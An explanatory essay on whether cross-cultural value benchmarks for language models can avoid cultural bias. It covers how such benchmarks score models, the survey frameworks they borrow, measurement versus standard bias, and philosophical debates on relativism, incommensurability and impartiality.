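# Ranking value systems across cultures: whether a benchmark can avoid cultural bias

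## What a cross-cultural value benchmark ranks

A value system is a set of values and their relative priorities. A person, a population or a religious tradition can hold one. The answers of a language model (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes replies to text) also show a pattern of priorities, and researchers treat that pattern as a value system, usually without taking a view on whether the model holds any values. A value benchmark is a fixed set of questions or scenarios, with a scoring rule, for comparing the values shown in models' answers. In a cross-cultural benchmark, the questions, or the human answers used as reference points, come from many societies.

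Part of the demand for such comparisons is political. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes governments that worry about relying on foreign-trained models with foreign norms built in, and that increasingly require audits of how well a model fits local norms. The results tend to be presented as a ranked list. For most benchmarks in use, a top rank doesn't show that a model has the best values, though it is natural to assume so.

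### From an answer to a score

GYROval is a simple value benchmark. Each item describes a short situation with two legitimate courses of action, and the model picks one, with no answer key. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the model's choices that fall on whichever side the researchers chose to count. The items combine seven themes, such as work and family, with four roles for the model and eight facets of value, giving 224 combinations split evenly between two value axes.

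Other benchmarks use ratings. *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) had models rate 75 statements about organisations from 1 to 7, for instance that orderliness matters even at the expense of experimentation, and averaged the ratings for each cultural dimension. It also used open questions, such as whether bonuses should depend on merit or be equal within a role. A panel of judge models (language models that grade other models' answers) scored each written reply from 1 to 7.

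Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025) use no multiple-choice questions in *Value Compass Benchmarks* because, they argue, such tests mostly measure whether a model can identify the approved answer rather than how it behaves. Instead, a model replies freely to each scenario, a separate program marks which values the reply expresses, and the score for each value is the average mark across scenarios and repeated replies. They also generate new scenarios designed to bring out differences between models, so the size of a gap between two models' scores doesn't show how much they differ on ordinary questions.

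In all of these designs somebody settled, before any answer came in, which direction counts as high.

### Where the dimensions come from

Benchmark builders rarely invent their own dimensions. They borrow them from four research programmes on human values.

The largest source is the World Values Survey, which has polled national samples since 1981. Its seventh wave (2017–22) reached 94,728 people in 64 countries or territories. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced its answers to two axes. One runs from sacred to secular values and reflects the weight people give to religion, authority and traditional family norms. The other runs from obedient to emancipative values and contrasts concern for economic and physical security with tolerance, gender equality and participation. The older version of their map labels these poles "survival" and "self-expression".

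Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, place a model on this map by asking it for the probability of each possible answer to ten survey items. They score each item as the probability-weighted average of its answers. For example, if a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to levels 1 to 4 of a national-pride question, its score would be 1.75. They then subtract the average human answer, divide by the spread of human answers, and flip the sign where necessary so that higher always means more secular or more self-expressive. The model's position on each axis is the unweighted mean of its scores on that axis's items.

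Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist, proposed that people everywhere recognise ten basic values but rank them differently: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition, conformity, benevolence and universalism. Some of these values conflict. Benevolence is concern for the welfare of people close to oneself, while universalism is concern for the welfare of everyone.

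In a 1980 book, Geert Hofstede introduced four national dimensions, each tied to a problem he thought every society must solve. They were power distance, which concerns inequality; uncertainty avoidance, which concerns the unknown; individualism–collectivism, which concerns the ties between people; and masculinity–femininity, which concerns emotional gender roles. He added long- versus short-term orientation in 1991. The GLOBE project (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness) built on his work. It collected 17,370 responses from 62 societies and used nine dimensions, several of which keep his names.

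Indices with the same name may measure different things. Hofstede and GLOBE both measure "uncertainty avoidance", but according to UQ Business School, their country rankings run in opposite directions. One researcher using Hofstede's scores concluded that the most corrupt countries avoid uncertainty most, and another using GLOBE's concluded the reverse. In *Avoiding uncertainty in Hofstede and GLOBE*, Venaik and Brewer (2010) attribute the conflict to differences in what the indices measure. Hofstede's index reflects stress. GLOBE has two indices, one for how far people follow rules and one for how far they would like rules to be followed, and these two are negatively related.

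Didenko and colleagues argue that scores from the Hofstede, Schwartz and Inglehart–Welzel frameworks cannot be converted into one another. For example, a score on Schwartz's self-direction does not correspond to any position on the Inglehart–Welzel scale between sacred and secular. Two scales may well correlate across countries, but a correlation does not provide a way to convert scores, so a ranking on Schwartz's values can neither confirm nor refute a ranking on the Inglehart–Welzel axes. Even within one framework, the units depend on the method. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, build the same map as Daryani and colleagues by a different statistical method and stretch it to fit the published version, so the two studies' "map units" are not the same.

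### Closeness, position and merit

Two cases help show what a ranking can mean. In the first, an official filling a public post can appoint his competent nephew or a better-qualified stranger. In the second, a daughter can spend her savings on treatment for her father, although the same money would save several strangers. Both cases set partiality, which gives extra weight to some people because of one's relation to them, against impartiality, which in some stated respect disregards who gains or loses. But the daughter owns her savings, while the official does not own the post, and the strangers in her case stand to lose their lives rather than a job, so a person can consistently condemn the official and defend the daughter.

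Suppose researchers give two models the official's case 100 times each. Model A appoints the stranger 90 times and Model B 60 times. Suppose a survey also finds that 65% of people in country P and 95% in country Q favour appointing the stranger. These invented figures support three different rankings.

A benchmark can rank models by how close their answers are to a population's. Model B is 5 percentage points away from country P and Model A is 25 away, so B ranks first. Measured against country Q, A is 5 points away and B is 35, so the order flips. In *WorldValuesBench*, Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) extend this calculation to questions with more than two answers. They rescale the answers to run from 0 to 1 and compute the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other. With two options, this is the difference in shares. They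 prefer it to measures that ignore the order of the options, since on a ten-point scale a model that answers 2 where people answer 1 is much less wrong than a model that answers 10. For a set of questions, *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) represents a population as a list of the shares in favour of each topic, which can be compared with a model's own list.

None of this shows who is right about the nephew. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) found that on the survey question of whether one would object to homosexual neighbours, the model she tested was closest to Russia and Vietnam and farthest from the Netherlands. Those distances don't establish whether a reader should be pleased or dismayed by the result.

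Closeness can also mean how well a model represents a population on request. Zhao and colleagues give a model a person's background and have it predict that person's answer. Daryani and colleagues name a country, and find that four recent models generally place 40 countries near their latest surveyed positions, though the placements lag by several years. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports a similar exercise with 101 survey questions and 13 country conditions. Predicting Egyptian answers accurately does not show that a model holds Egyptian values, since an anthropologist could predict them without sharing those values.

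It is reasonable to want a model's values to be close to those of the society that uses it, on the grounds that a model ought to fit its society. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* relies on a similar idea when it proposes that regulators continuously compare AI systems with national survey samples. But that a model ought to fit its society is an extra assumption. Even with it, closeness shows only that one model suits country P better than another does, not that country P's values are better than country Q's.

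**Position on an axis.** If the researchers count how often each model appoints the stranger, Model A scores 0.90 and Model B 0.60. Counting appointments of the nephew instead would turn the same answers into scores of 0.10 and 0.40 and put Model B first. Karinshak and colleagues warn that high and low scores on the GLOBE dimensions are not "better" or "worse", and the warning applies to any axis of this type. In Nguyen and Ahmad's results, GPT-4o scores 3.66 on the self-expression axis and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 1.28, while on the secular axis Claude is slightly higher, at 0.39 to GPT-4o's 0.18. Ranking the two overall makes little sense until somebody explains why a model should score high on either axis.

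**Merit against a moral standard.** The final ranking adds the rule that an official ought to appoint the better-qualified candidate. Under this rule, Model A acts rightly in 90% of its answers and Model B in 60%. These scores are identical to the axis scores, but the rule now justifies the claim that A's answers are better. It also justifies the same claim about whole populations, placing country Q (0.95) above country P (0.65). If the rule were instead a duty to help a competent relative, B and P would rank higher. A survey cannot establish which rule is right, because it measures only how many people accept each. Moral relativists, who hold that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a framework such as a culture's, deny that there is any neutral way to choose.

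An answer key suggests that a benchmark may rank by merit, but doesn't prove it. Didenko and colleagues separate contrastive items, in which both options are legitimate, from evaluative items, in which an answer can be wrong. MoralChoice, an earlier collection, contains both kinds. Annotators largely agreed about what to do in 687 of its scenarios and reached no consensus on 680. Didenko and colleagues also count CulturalBench as evaluative, although it tests knowledge of cultures. A wrong answer there is a factual error about how some people live, so a high score shows that a model is well informed.

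In practice the three rankings get mixed together. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains the two axes in neutral terms, notes that populations drift towards the secular and self-expressive corner as they grow richer and better educated, and concludes that humanity is in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression". The drift is a finding about position, but calling it "progression", in the sense of moral improvement, is a judgment of merit that the survey data do not contain. Value Compass mixes the rankings less obviously. Its users can weight the values as they like, or correlate a model's profile with a country's Schwartz scores, which is a closeness ranking. But its main page also ranks models, by default, on their average over all dimensions of a value system. This is reasonable for a safety checklist but hard to interpret for Schwartz's values, because expressing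 power raises the average as much as expressing benevolence does. The default also fits poorly with Yao and colleagues' own description of values as "often incommensurable".

### Two places where bias can enter

People who call a value benchmark culturally biased may mean that its standard is biased or that its measurement is. The standard is biased if it assumes one culture's contested norms, so that others lose marks for disagreeing with them. The measurement is biased if two groups or models with the same values get different scores because of wording, language, format or response habits.

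A benchmark's measurements can be biased even if it has no moral standard. Nguyen and Ahmad kept the survey questions fixed and changed only the tone of the accompanying instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative. Mistral-7B moved by up to 2.41 map units, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the self-expression axis, while Qwen2.5-3B hardly moved. Response habits can distort results as much. In the LLM-GLOBE study, the Chinese model GLM-4 gave high ratings on all nine dimensions. On power distance, the acceptance of hierarchy, it averaged 6.44 out of 7 when rating statements but 2.19 when judges graded its written answers. The two figures can hardly both be right about the same value, and Karinshak and colleagues attribute such patterns in the ratings to how a model uses the scale.

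GYROval has a similar weakness, which Didenko and colleagues report themselves. They could identify the counted side by its wording in 141 items, and it was the second option in 129 of them. A model that always chose the second option would score about 0.91 on those 141 items. Their pilot study found no substantial effect of option order, but they did not keep the details needed to check how small an effect it could have detected.

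The opposite case would be a test built on the daughter's dilemma with exact translations, stable answers and measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same level of a trait give the same expected answers whatever group they belong to. Its key awards a mark only for saving the strangers. In a population where 80% believe that a child must pay for a parent's treatment, the score is 0.20, which accurately measures the share of people who agree with the key. If the key is biased, better translation will not help, because the population loses marks for views it actually holds.

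The two complaints therefore need different checks. Researchers can check for bias in the measurement by asking the same respondents again in another wording, order or language and seeing whether the scores change. They can check for bias in the standard by keeping the answers as they are and asking who would reject the answer key, and on what grounds. A ranking that shows only closeness or position has no answer key to reject, unless readers take a higher rank to mean better values.

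## Whether value systems can be compared: the relativist objection

Moral relativists object to rankings by merit, since rankings by closeness or position have no answer key for them to reject. Their objection has five steps:

1. Societies disagree deeply about basic moral questions.
2. Reasoning and evidence cannot settle many of these disagreements.
3. So moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the standards of some society, and no standard has authority over all societies.
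4. To rank value systems by merit, one needs a standard with authority over every system in the ranking.
5. So nobody can rank value systems by merit.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises. Step 5 follows from steps 3 and 4, so anyone who wants to rank value systems by merit has to reject an earlier step.

### Descriptive, metaethical and normative relativism

The word "relativism" covers three claims. Descriptive relativism is roughly step 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines it as the claim that societies disagree about morality deeply and widely, and that their disagreements matter more than their agreements. Metaethical relativism is step 3. Normative relativism is a claim about conduct. In *Moral relativism* (1998), the philosopher David Wong defines it as the doctrine that it is wrong to judge, or interfere with, the practices of people who have adopted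 a different morality.

Suppose most people in one society think an official filling a post ought to choose his competent nephew, and most people in another think he ought to choose a better-qualified stranger. A descriptive relativist says this difference is deep. A metaethical relativist adds that "he ought to choose the stranger" is true by the second society's standards and false by the first's. A normative relativist says the second society should not condemn the first.

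Moral disagreement between societies doesn't by itself establish metaethical relativism. James Rachels makes this point in a textbook chapter, "The Challenge of Cultural Relativism", by comparing moral disagreement to disagreement about the shape of the earth. Some societies have believed that the earth is flat, but nobody infers that it has no real shape. Similarly, when two societies disagree about morality, one of them may be wrong.

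Premise 2 is meant to fill this gap but only partly does. If reasoning can't settle a moral question, there may still be a true answer that nobody can know, as moral sceptics believe. Or moral judgments may express attitudes and be neither true nor false, even relative to a society. Step 3 therefore doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2 alone. A relativist must also show that relativism explains the deadlock better than these rivals do. This flaw in the argument does little to help someone who wants to rank value systems by merit, though, because if the sceptic is right, any such ranking is a guess. The objection keeps nearly all its force if step 3 is weakened to the claim that nobody can show that a standard has authority over all societies.

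Normative relativism doesn't follow from metaethical relativism either. A metaethical relativist can't hold that tolerance is a duty for everyone, because on her view no duty applies to everyone. Nor can she say that it is a duty in each society, since intolerance may be right by some societies' standards. Wong tried to connect the two positions by adding the moral principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If one society prizes free speech and another restricts its press for the good of the community, the first may have no justification for interfering that the second has reason to accept. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this gives a reason for tolerance only to people who accept the added principle.

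Publishing a ranking is also different from interfering. The publisher judges a society's values but leaves its practices alone, so only a ban on judging would rule out publishing the ranking. A government that refused to buy low-ranked models would be closer to interfering.

### The anthropologists' statement of 1947

Much of relativism's political appeal comes from anthropology. In 1947, UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, ran a global survey to support the work of a United Nations human rights commission led by Eleanor Roosevelt. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits responded with a "Statement on Human Rights". According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, he argued that "universal" rights encoded Euro-American ideas of the individual and private property, and would end up serving imperialist aims.

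Accounts differ on whose statement this was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes it to the American Anthropological Association, and summarises it as declaring that moral values are relative to cultures and that there is no way to show that one culture's values are better than another's. The Association now says that Herskovits wrote it in a personal capacity, and that it only later came to represent something like an official position.

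Herskovits makes two complaints that are in tension. The first is that the standard is biased toward Euro-American notions. This could be true even if relativism is false, since a list of rights drawn up in one region may omit things that matter everywhere. The second, that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's, is much more general. It weakens the case against imperialism because, if it is right, nobody can show that an empire's values are worse than those of the peoples it rules. A relativist can condemn conquest by the standards of the conquered, but that condemnation has no authority over an empire whose own standards approve of conquest.

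The Association later took a very different position. By the 1990s anthropologists were combining research with human rights activism, notably for vulnerable indigenous populations, and in June 1999 the members adopted the American Anthropological Association's *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights* (1999). It takes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as its baseline but adds collective rights and a right to a clean environment. It also commits the Association to protest when any culture or society denies people, including its own members, the opportunity to realise their "capacity for culture". The 2020 statement describes human rights as inherent in human existence, but it calls earlier attempts to write them down culture-bound and opposes any jurisdiction imposing its own interpretation on another.

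This change of mind shows that people who take cultural difference very seriously can adopt a named standard, apply it to every society and expect to revise it, though no vote could refute metaethical relativism itself.

### How deep the disagreement goes

Two societies can share a value and act differently because their circumstances differ. For example, Rachels argued that parents in Arctic communities that practised infanticide cared for their children as much as parents elsewhere, but lived so close to starvation that they could not always keep every newborn alive. The nephew's appointment may be a similar case. Where courts are unreliable and contracts hard to enforce, an official may appoint a relative because he has no other way to find a colleague he can trust. A survey would then record as a difference in values what is mainly a difference in conditions.

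In *Descriptive relativism* (1998), Wong gives the relativist's reply that this explanation can't cover disputes over eating animals, the moral status of the foetus, or sacrificing one innocent person for the sake of a hundred. Two people can agree about everything that happens in a slaughterhouse and still disagree about whether to eat meat. Rachels also argued that no society could survive without some common rules, such as a duty to care for infants and a ban on murder. He is probably right, but the agreement is limited, because a ban on murder doesn't settle which killings count as murder.

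Donald Davidson argued that very extensive disagreement is impossible because we can't translate people's words without attributing many true beliefs to them. If an interpreter translates a foreign word as "tree" and the speakers then seem to have one false belief after another about trees, at some point it is more reasonable to conclude that the word means something else. Davidson thought the same was true of moral words, so that people can disagree about what is good only if they already agree about a great deal. The argument works less well for words that describe human reactions. People differ widely over what is amusing, and we don't conclude that the word has been mistranslated. If "wrong" is more like "amusing" than "tree", Davidson's argument allows for a lot of moral disagreement.

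Philippa Foot replied that moral concepts have limits on their content. Not just anything can count as rude, and she argued that the same is true of virtues such as courage. But if courage means facing difficulty for the sake of some good, a warrior and a pacifist can both admire it and still disagree about which acts are courageous. If it means facing death in battle, they may agree about which acts are courageous, but the pacifist no longer admires them. Foot later conceded part of this. She concluded that moral concepts and human nature settle some questions for everyone, for example that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong, while other judgments may be true by one society's standards and false by another's.

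Even if Davidson and Foot are right, they show mainly that people recognise many of the same values. People who recognise all ten of Schwartz's values can still disagree about whether self-direction should take priority over tradition, and value benchmarks record this kind of disagreement. Premise 1 therefore survives as a claim about priorities, which is weaker than the claim that societies live by wholly different moralities.

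Michele Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), doubted that anthropologists had established descriptive relativism. She objected to treating cultures as self-contained wholes with a single moral outlook, because their members argue with one another about what their own traditions require. Her objection challenges the phrase "relative to a society" in step 3. Somebody whose religion forbids abortion and whose nation permits it belongs to two groups with opposite standards, and relativism by itself doesn't determine which standard applies to her. The objection doesn't show that people agree, and quarrels within societies might even add to the total amount of disagreement.

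The same problem affects national scores, since people who disagree with the majority also belong to the country. The majority may even be wrong by its own standards. Relativists who want to allow for moral mistakes usually say that what is right in a society depends on what its fundamental standards imply, which people can misjudge. On this view, a survey average does not settle what is right, even relative to the society surveyed.

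### Relativists who still allow judgments

Objectivists, who believe that some moral judgments are true for everyone, reject premise 2. They argue that at least one side in a typical disagreement has made a factual or logical mistake, often because of prejudice or self-interest. Some try to derive a common standard from practical reason, as Kant did, or from human nature, as Aristotle did. Relativists answer that arguments about Kant and Aristotle are as hard to settle as the moral disputes they are supposed to resolve. Objectivists can reply that nobody has settled the argument about relativism either. If lack of resolution rules out objective truth in morality, it seems to rule out the objective truth of relativism too, unless the relativist can show that the two debates differ.

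Benchmark builders have to work before this dispute is settled, but several philosophers who defend some form of relativism leave considerable room for comparing value systems.

Gilbert Harman's argument concerns judgments that a person ought to do something, which he called inner judgments. On this account, saying that the official ought to appoint the stranger implies that the official has reasons that can motivate him to do so. He is likely to have such reasons only if he has agreed with other people, perhaps without saying so, on how to behave; being rational is not enough. The judgment therefore does not apply to an official outside the agreement.

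Many philosophers think that an obligation can apply to someone even if it doesn't motivate them. Another objection is that the powerful may have dictated the terms of a moral agreement. The weak might then have been prudent to agree, but the agreement might still lack moral authority. And if Harman is right about inner judgments, that limits what we can tell the official he ought to do. Whether we can compare a system in which officials appoint relatives with one in which they don't is a separate question.

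Bernard Williams rejected the idea that ethical outlooks are valid only relative to a society, but he defended a "relativism of distance". He called a confrontation with another outlook real if people could adopt that outlook without losing their grip on reality, and notional if they know about it but could not live by it. Nobody today could live as a medieval samurai, so Williams thought it inappropriate to call the samurai's outlook just or unjust. But an outlook that nobody today could adopt may still be unjust.

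The doubt hardly matters for cross-cultural benchmarks, because they compare living societies. People migrate between these societies and sometimes adopt one another's values, so most confrontations between their value systems are real, and Williams thought appraisal appropriate in real confrontations. But he thought that even then, reasoning might fail to settle the disagreement.

Wong's own theory, pluralistic relativism, goes furthest towards a ranking. Wong believes that there is more than one true morality, but that human nature and the conditions of human life rule some moralities out. A morality has to promote social cooperation and individual flourishing. It must include some form of reciprocity, the return of good for good, because most people are somewhat self-interested. It must also leave room for the personal point of view, because people become effective agents only through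 personal relationships such as those in a family. A code that did not allow a daughter any special concern for her father would presumably fail. Many moralities meet these requirements, and they often contain the same values in different orders of priority.

This ranks moralities on two levels. Those that meet the constraints stand above those that don't, and no adequate morality ranks above another. How many fall short is disputed. David Copp, who defends a related view, ties justified moral codes to needs he thinks all societies share, such as maintaining their population and system of cooperation across generations, and expects the codes to be much alike. Wong allows for more variety. An objectivist could accept the same two-level ranking and say that several moralities are permissible for everyone, without claiming that moral truth is relative.

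### Incomparability without relativism

A complete ranking might be impossible even if objectivists are right. Isaiah Berlin thought that liberty and equality, like justice and mercy, are objective values that conflict and have no common measure. He called this pluralism and rejected the label "relativism".

Two items are incomparable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Philosophers' terms vary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls this relation incommensurability and uses "incomparable" only for pairs that stand in no positive value relation.

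The best-known argument that such pairs exist is the small-improvement argument, named by Ruth Chang. Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. To apply the argument to value systems, let K be a system that puts care for parents first and allows individuals little freedom, and let L be one that puts freedom first and leaves many old people on their own.

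1. K is neither better nor worse than L.
2. K+, which is K with a slightly stronger commitment to honesty in public office, is better than K.
3. K+ is not better than L.
4. So K and L are not equally good, because anything better than K would then be better than L.

If the premises are true, no single score can represent these systems correctly. One of two scores must be higher or they must be equal, so any scoring will place K above L, L above K, or the two in a tie, and all three are false. For instance, if K and L each get 70 and K+ gets 71, K+ ranks above L, contrary to premise 3.

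Critics of the argument mostly attack the first and third premises. Some say that one system is better, or that the two are equal, but that we can't tell which is the case. Others, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that K is better than L. Broome also argued that vagueness and incomparability can't coexist, but his argument depends on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples.

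Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that two items can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly worse than Mozart, who is therefore comparable with him. She assumes that one small difference, in one dimension, can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Working back up the series, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Since the small-improvement argument has excluded better, worse and equal, some other relation must hold between them.

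Chang's step-by-step reasoning is open to question. Removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet if we keep removing single grains, we eventually have no heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with" in a similar way. *Parity and Comparability* (2016) raises a different worry, that the assumption about small differences begs the question, because someone who believes in incomparable pairs has no reason to grant it.

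Giving each value system a range of scores, and calling one system better only when its whole range lies above the other's, does not avoid the problem if small improvements are possible on both sides. K+ is better than K but not better than L, so the bottom of K+'s range lies above the top of K's but not above the top of L's. The top of L's range is therefore higher than the top of K's. Now let L+ be a slightly improved L that is better than L but not better than K. By the same reasoning, the top of K's range is higher than the top of L's, which is a contradiction. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang offers a mathematical proof that representing values as intervals is incompatible with parity.

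Whether K and L are on a par or incomparable matters more for choosing between them than for ranking them. If they are on a par, Chang thinks a person may still be able to make a justified choice between them. Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses parity as the case in which it is rational to prefer either item to the other, so one government could adopt K and another L without either being unreasonable. A published ranking should leave the pair unordered whether they are on a par or incomparable. It should also leave them unordered if the problem is ignorance or vagueness, since putting K first would mean claiming more than anybody knows.

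Even if K and L cannot be compared with each other, a third system that permits slavery and neglects old people may be worse than both. The result is a partial ranking, which orders some pairs and leaves others unordered.

Chang also assumes that when one thing is better than another, it is better in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. If that consideration is the share of answers that appoint the stranger, any two value systems can be compared. Comparison is harder when a benchmark combines benevolence, tradition and self-direction into one total. The total needs weights, and each set of weights fixes the rate at which a gain in one value makes up for a loss in another. Berlin claims that for some values no such rate exists.

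### Ranking by a declared standard

Premise 4, that a ranking by merit needs a standard with authority over every system in it, is the weakest part of the relativist objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, relativists themselves typically deny that judging one society better than another requires a non-relative foundation. A relativist whose society values appointment by merit can call its practice better than a rival's, provided she means better by the standards she accepts.

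Some relativists would tell a researcher to judge each society by its own standards. She would then need a different answer key for each society. She could still measure how well each society meets its own standards, but a society with undemanding standards would rank highest.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) make the best-developed case against benchmarks that rank value systems. In *Metaethical perspectives on "benchmarking" AI ethics*, they argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark needs a ground truth, a set of correct answers to compare with a model's outputs. For ethics, those answers would be moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, and philosophers dispute whether such facts exist. Researchers who score models as more or less ethical therefore assume a contested theory.

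LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in many languages that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A researcher could score a car's software by how closely its choices match the players' average choices. LaCroix and Luccioni object that this would measure agreement with a group of people, and that what people say they want doesn't establish what a car ought to do. They also worry that a company could advertise a high score as proof that its product is more ethical than a competitor's.

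They add an argument that would apply even if moral facts existed. There are too many rare situations for any dataset to include, and a mistake in one of them may do serious harm. A chess program in an unfamiliar position can at worst lose the game, but a system that makes decisions about patients or traffic can injure someone.

Neither argument undermines a ranking by a declared standard. Suppose a benchmark's published rule is that an answer is correct when the official appoints the better-qualified candidate. Whether an answer follows that rule is a matter of fact, even if there are no moral facts. LaCroix and Luccioni come close to granting this when they allow that it might be possible to benchmark social conventions, and say that researchers must define what they mean before calling a model ethical. They would add, fairly, that the definition is open to criticism and that the score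 measures only a proxy for ethics, but the score can still be correct by the declared standard.

A high score shows that a model followed the rule in most of the benchmark's items, but the model may still break it in the long tail of situations unlike them. This is a serious limitation, but it applies to any finite test, including tests of translation. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend asking instead how far a system is aligned with a stated set of values, but this has the same limitation because it also requires testing the system on a limited number of cases.

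LaCroix and Luccioni's advice to ask whose values are at stake is more useful than their impossibility claim. They write that even if utilitarianism were the correct moral theory, one would still have to ask whose utility counts. Similarly, a score for "integrity" leaves open whose values are being measured. A benchmark can make this clear by reporting the share of answers consistent with a particular country's civil-service rules and naming the people who wrote the items. LaCroix and Luccioni also say that values are "unambiguously relative", which is true if it means that values always belong to somebody. But it doesn't follow that no values are better than others. That conclusion would require the argument of steps 1 to 3.

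A ranking by a declared standard means that one model's answers are better than another's if one accepts that rule. Two rankings based on opposite rules therefore don't contradict each other, just as "the sun is shining" can be true in one place and false in another. Critics of relativism object that people who argue about nepotism believe they disagree. Those people do still disagree about what to do, since an official with one post to fill can't follow both rules.

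Relativists deny that the standard binds people who reject it. Citizens of a low-scoring country can accept every number in the table and still deny that they have any reason to change. The ranking does not show that they are wrong, so a critic has to give them some other reason. The most promising reasons start from something they already accept, such as their own constitution or a treaty their government has signed. On one reading, the United States came to reject slavery this way, as opponents drew out the implications of values that other Americans already professed. The method works only where there is some common ground. In disputes about whether to favor kin over strangers, defenders of impartiality think that equal regard for everyone affected can provide it.

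## Turning impartiality into a score

A ranking can use equal regard for everyone affected as its declared standard only if researchers can tell whether a model's answers show it. They can't simply check for equal treatment, because defenders of impartiality praise some unequal treatment, such as an official appointing the better-qualified of two candidates. These defenders object only when the outcome depends on differences between people that should not count, so a test has to specify which differences those are.

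### Impartial in what respect, and towards whom

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Gert held that a person is impartial in a given respect, towards a given group, if her actions in that respect don't depend on which members of the group gain or lose by them. For example, a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee may be impartial among her children in the care she gives them, and among the applicants in deciding whom to hire, and still care more for her own children than for anybody else's. We therefore can't say whether she is impartial without specifying a group and a respect.

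Impartiality in Gert's sense need not be admirable. A killer who chooses his victims for their resemblance to a celebrity may be impartial about their religion. A father who tosses a coin to decide which of two sons gets an heirloom is impartial between them, but he does wrong if he has already promised it to one of them. A model could likewise get a perfect score for impartiality while giving terrible answers.

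To make the definition checkable by a program, let s be a situation with two parties and J(s) a judgment about it, for example that the first party should get the job. A swap π exchanges one or more of the parties' attributes, such as their nationalities, and leaves the rest of the situation unchanged. The judgment is impartial relative to a set of swaps if J(π(s)) = J(s) for every swap π in the set. In the example, the judgment must still be that the first party should get the job after any of these swaps.

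The result depends heavily on which exchanges the set includes. If it includes none, every judgment passes. If it includes exchanging the candidates' qualifications, anyone who appoints on merit fails, because the exchange makes the second candidate the better one. A useful set includes some exchanges and leaves out others, and philosophers have proposed several methods that help choose them.

### Devices for choosing the swaps

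One test of impartiality is universalizability. Its weakest form requires people to judge their own actions by the standards they apply to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a sincere racist could meet this requirement if he thinks everyone, including the people his view harms, ought to accept it. The weak form rules out special treatment for oneself but still allows judgments to depend on race. A stronger form requires that people would still endorse a judgment if they were any of the people concerned. The racist's judgment would almost certainly fail, but so would many reasonable ones, since a thief may not endorse his own sentence. Kant asked instead whether one could will the judgment as a universal law without contradiction. David Wiggins objected that forgiving a debt out of generosity seems to fail Kant's test, although nobody thinks it wrong.

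Adam Smith recommended looking at a conflict of interests from the viewpoint of a third person who has no particular connection with either side. Taking the view of this impartial spectator keeps the judge's own relationships out of the decision. Later philosophers made the spectator fully informed and free of emotion. Critics replied that someone who cared about nothing would be a poor judge of whom to help. Making the spectator wise doesn't solve the problem, because people who are not wise can't work out what a wise spectator would decide.

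John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know who they are, what position they will hold or what they will want from life, so they can't choose principles that favour themselves. Rawls concluded that they would choose extensive equal liberties, and would accept inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment, in which the chooser has an equal chance of ending up in every position, and arrived at a version of utilitarianism.

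Suppose three groups of equal size could have well-being levels of either 9, 9 and 3 or 6, 6 and 6. Harsanyi's chooser prefers the unequal arrangement because its average is 7 instead of 6. Under Rawls's principle, the equal arrangement is better because its worst-off group has 6 instead of 3. Both verdicts stay the same however the groups trade places, so both are impartial in this sense, and no swap test can show which is right.

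The same thing happens with the direct approach of giving everyone's interests equal weight and adding them up. William Godwin imagined a burning building containing a chambermaid and an archbishop whose writings would benefit thousands of readers. He would save the archbishop even if the chambermaid were his own mother. This unequal treatment follows from equal weights because the readers' interests count too. John Taurek denied that different people's goods can be added up. He argued that a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five others should toss a coin, which gives each swimmer an equal chance. A lifeguard who always saves the five and one who always tosses a coin can both ignore the swimmers' families and nationalities.

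The daughter could use her savings to pay for her father's treatment or to save several strangers. An answer key that gives a mark only for saving the strangers assumes both that kinship doesn't count and that the number of people saved does.

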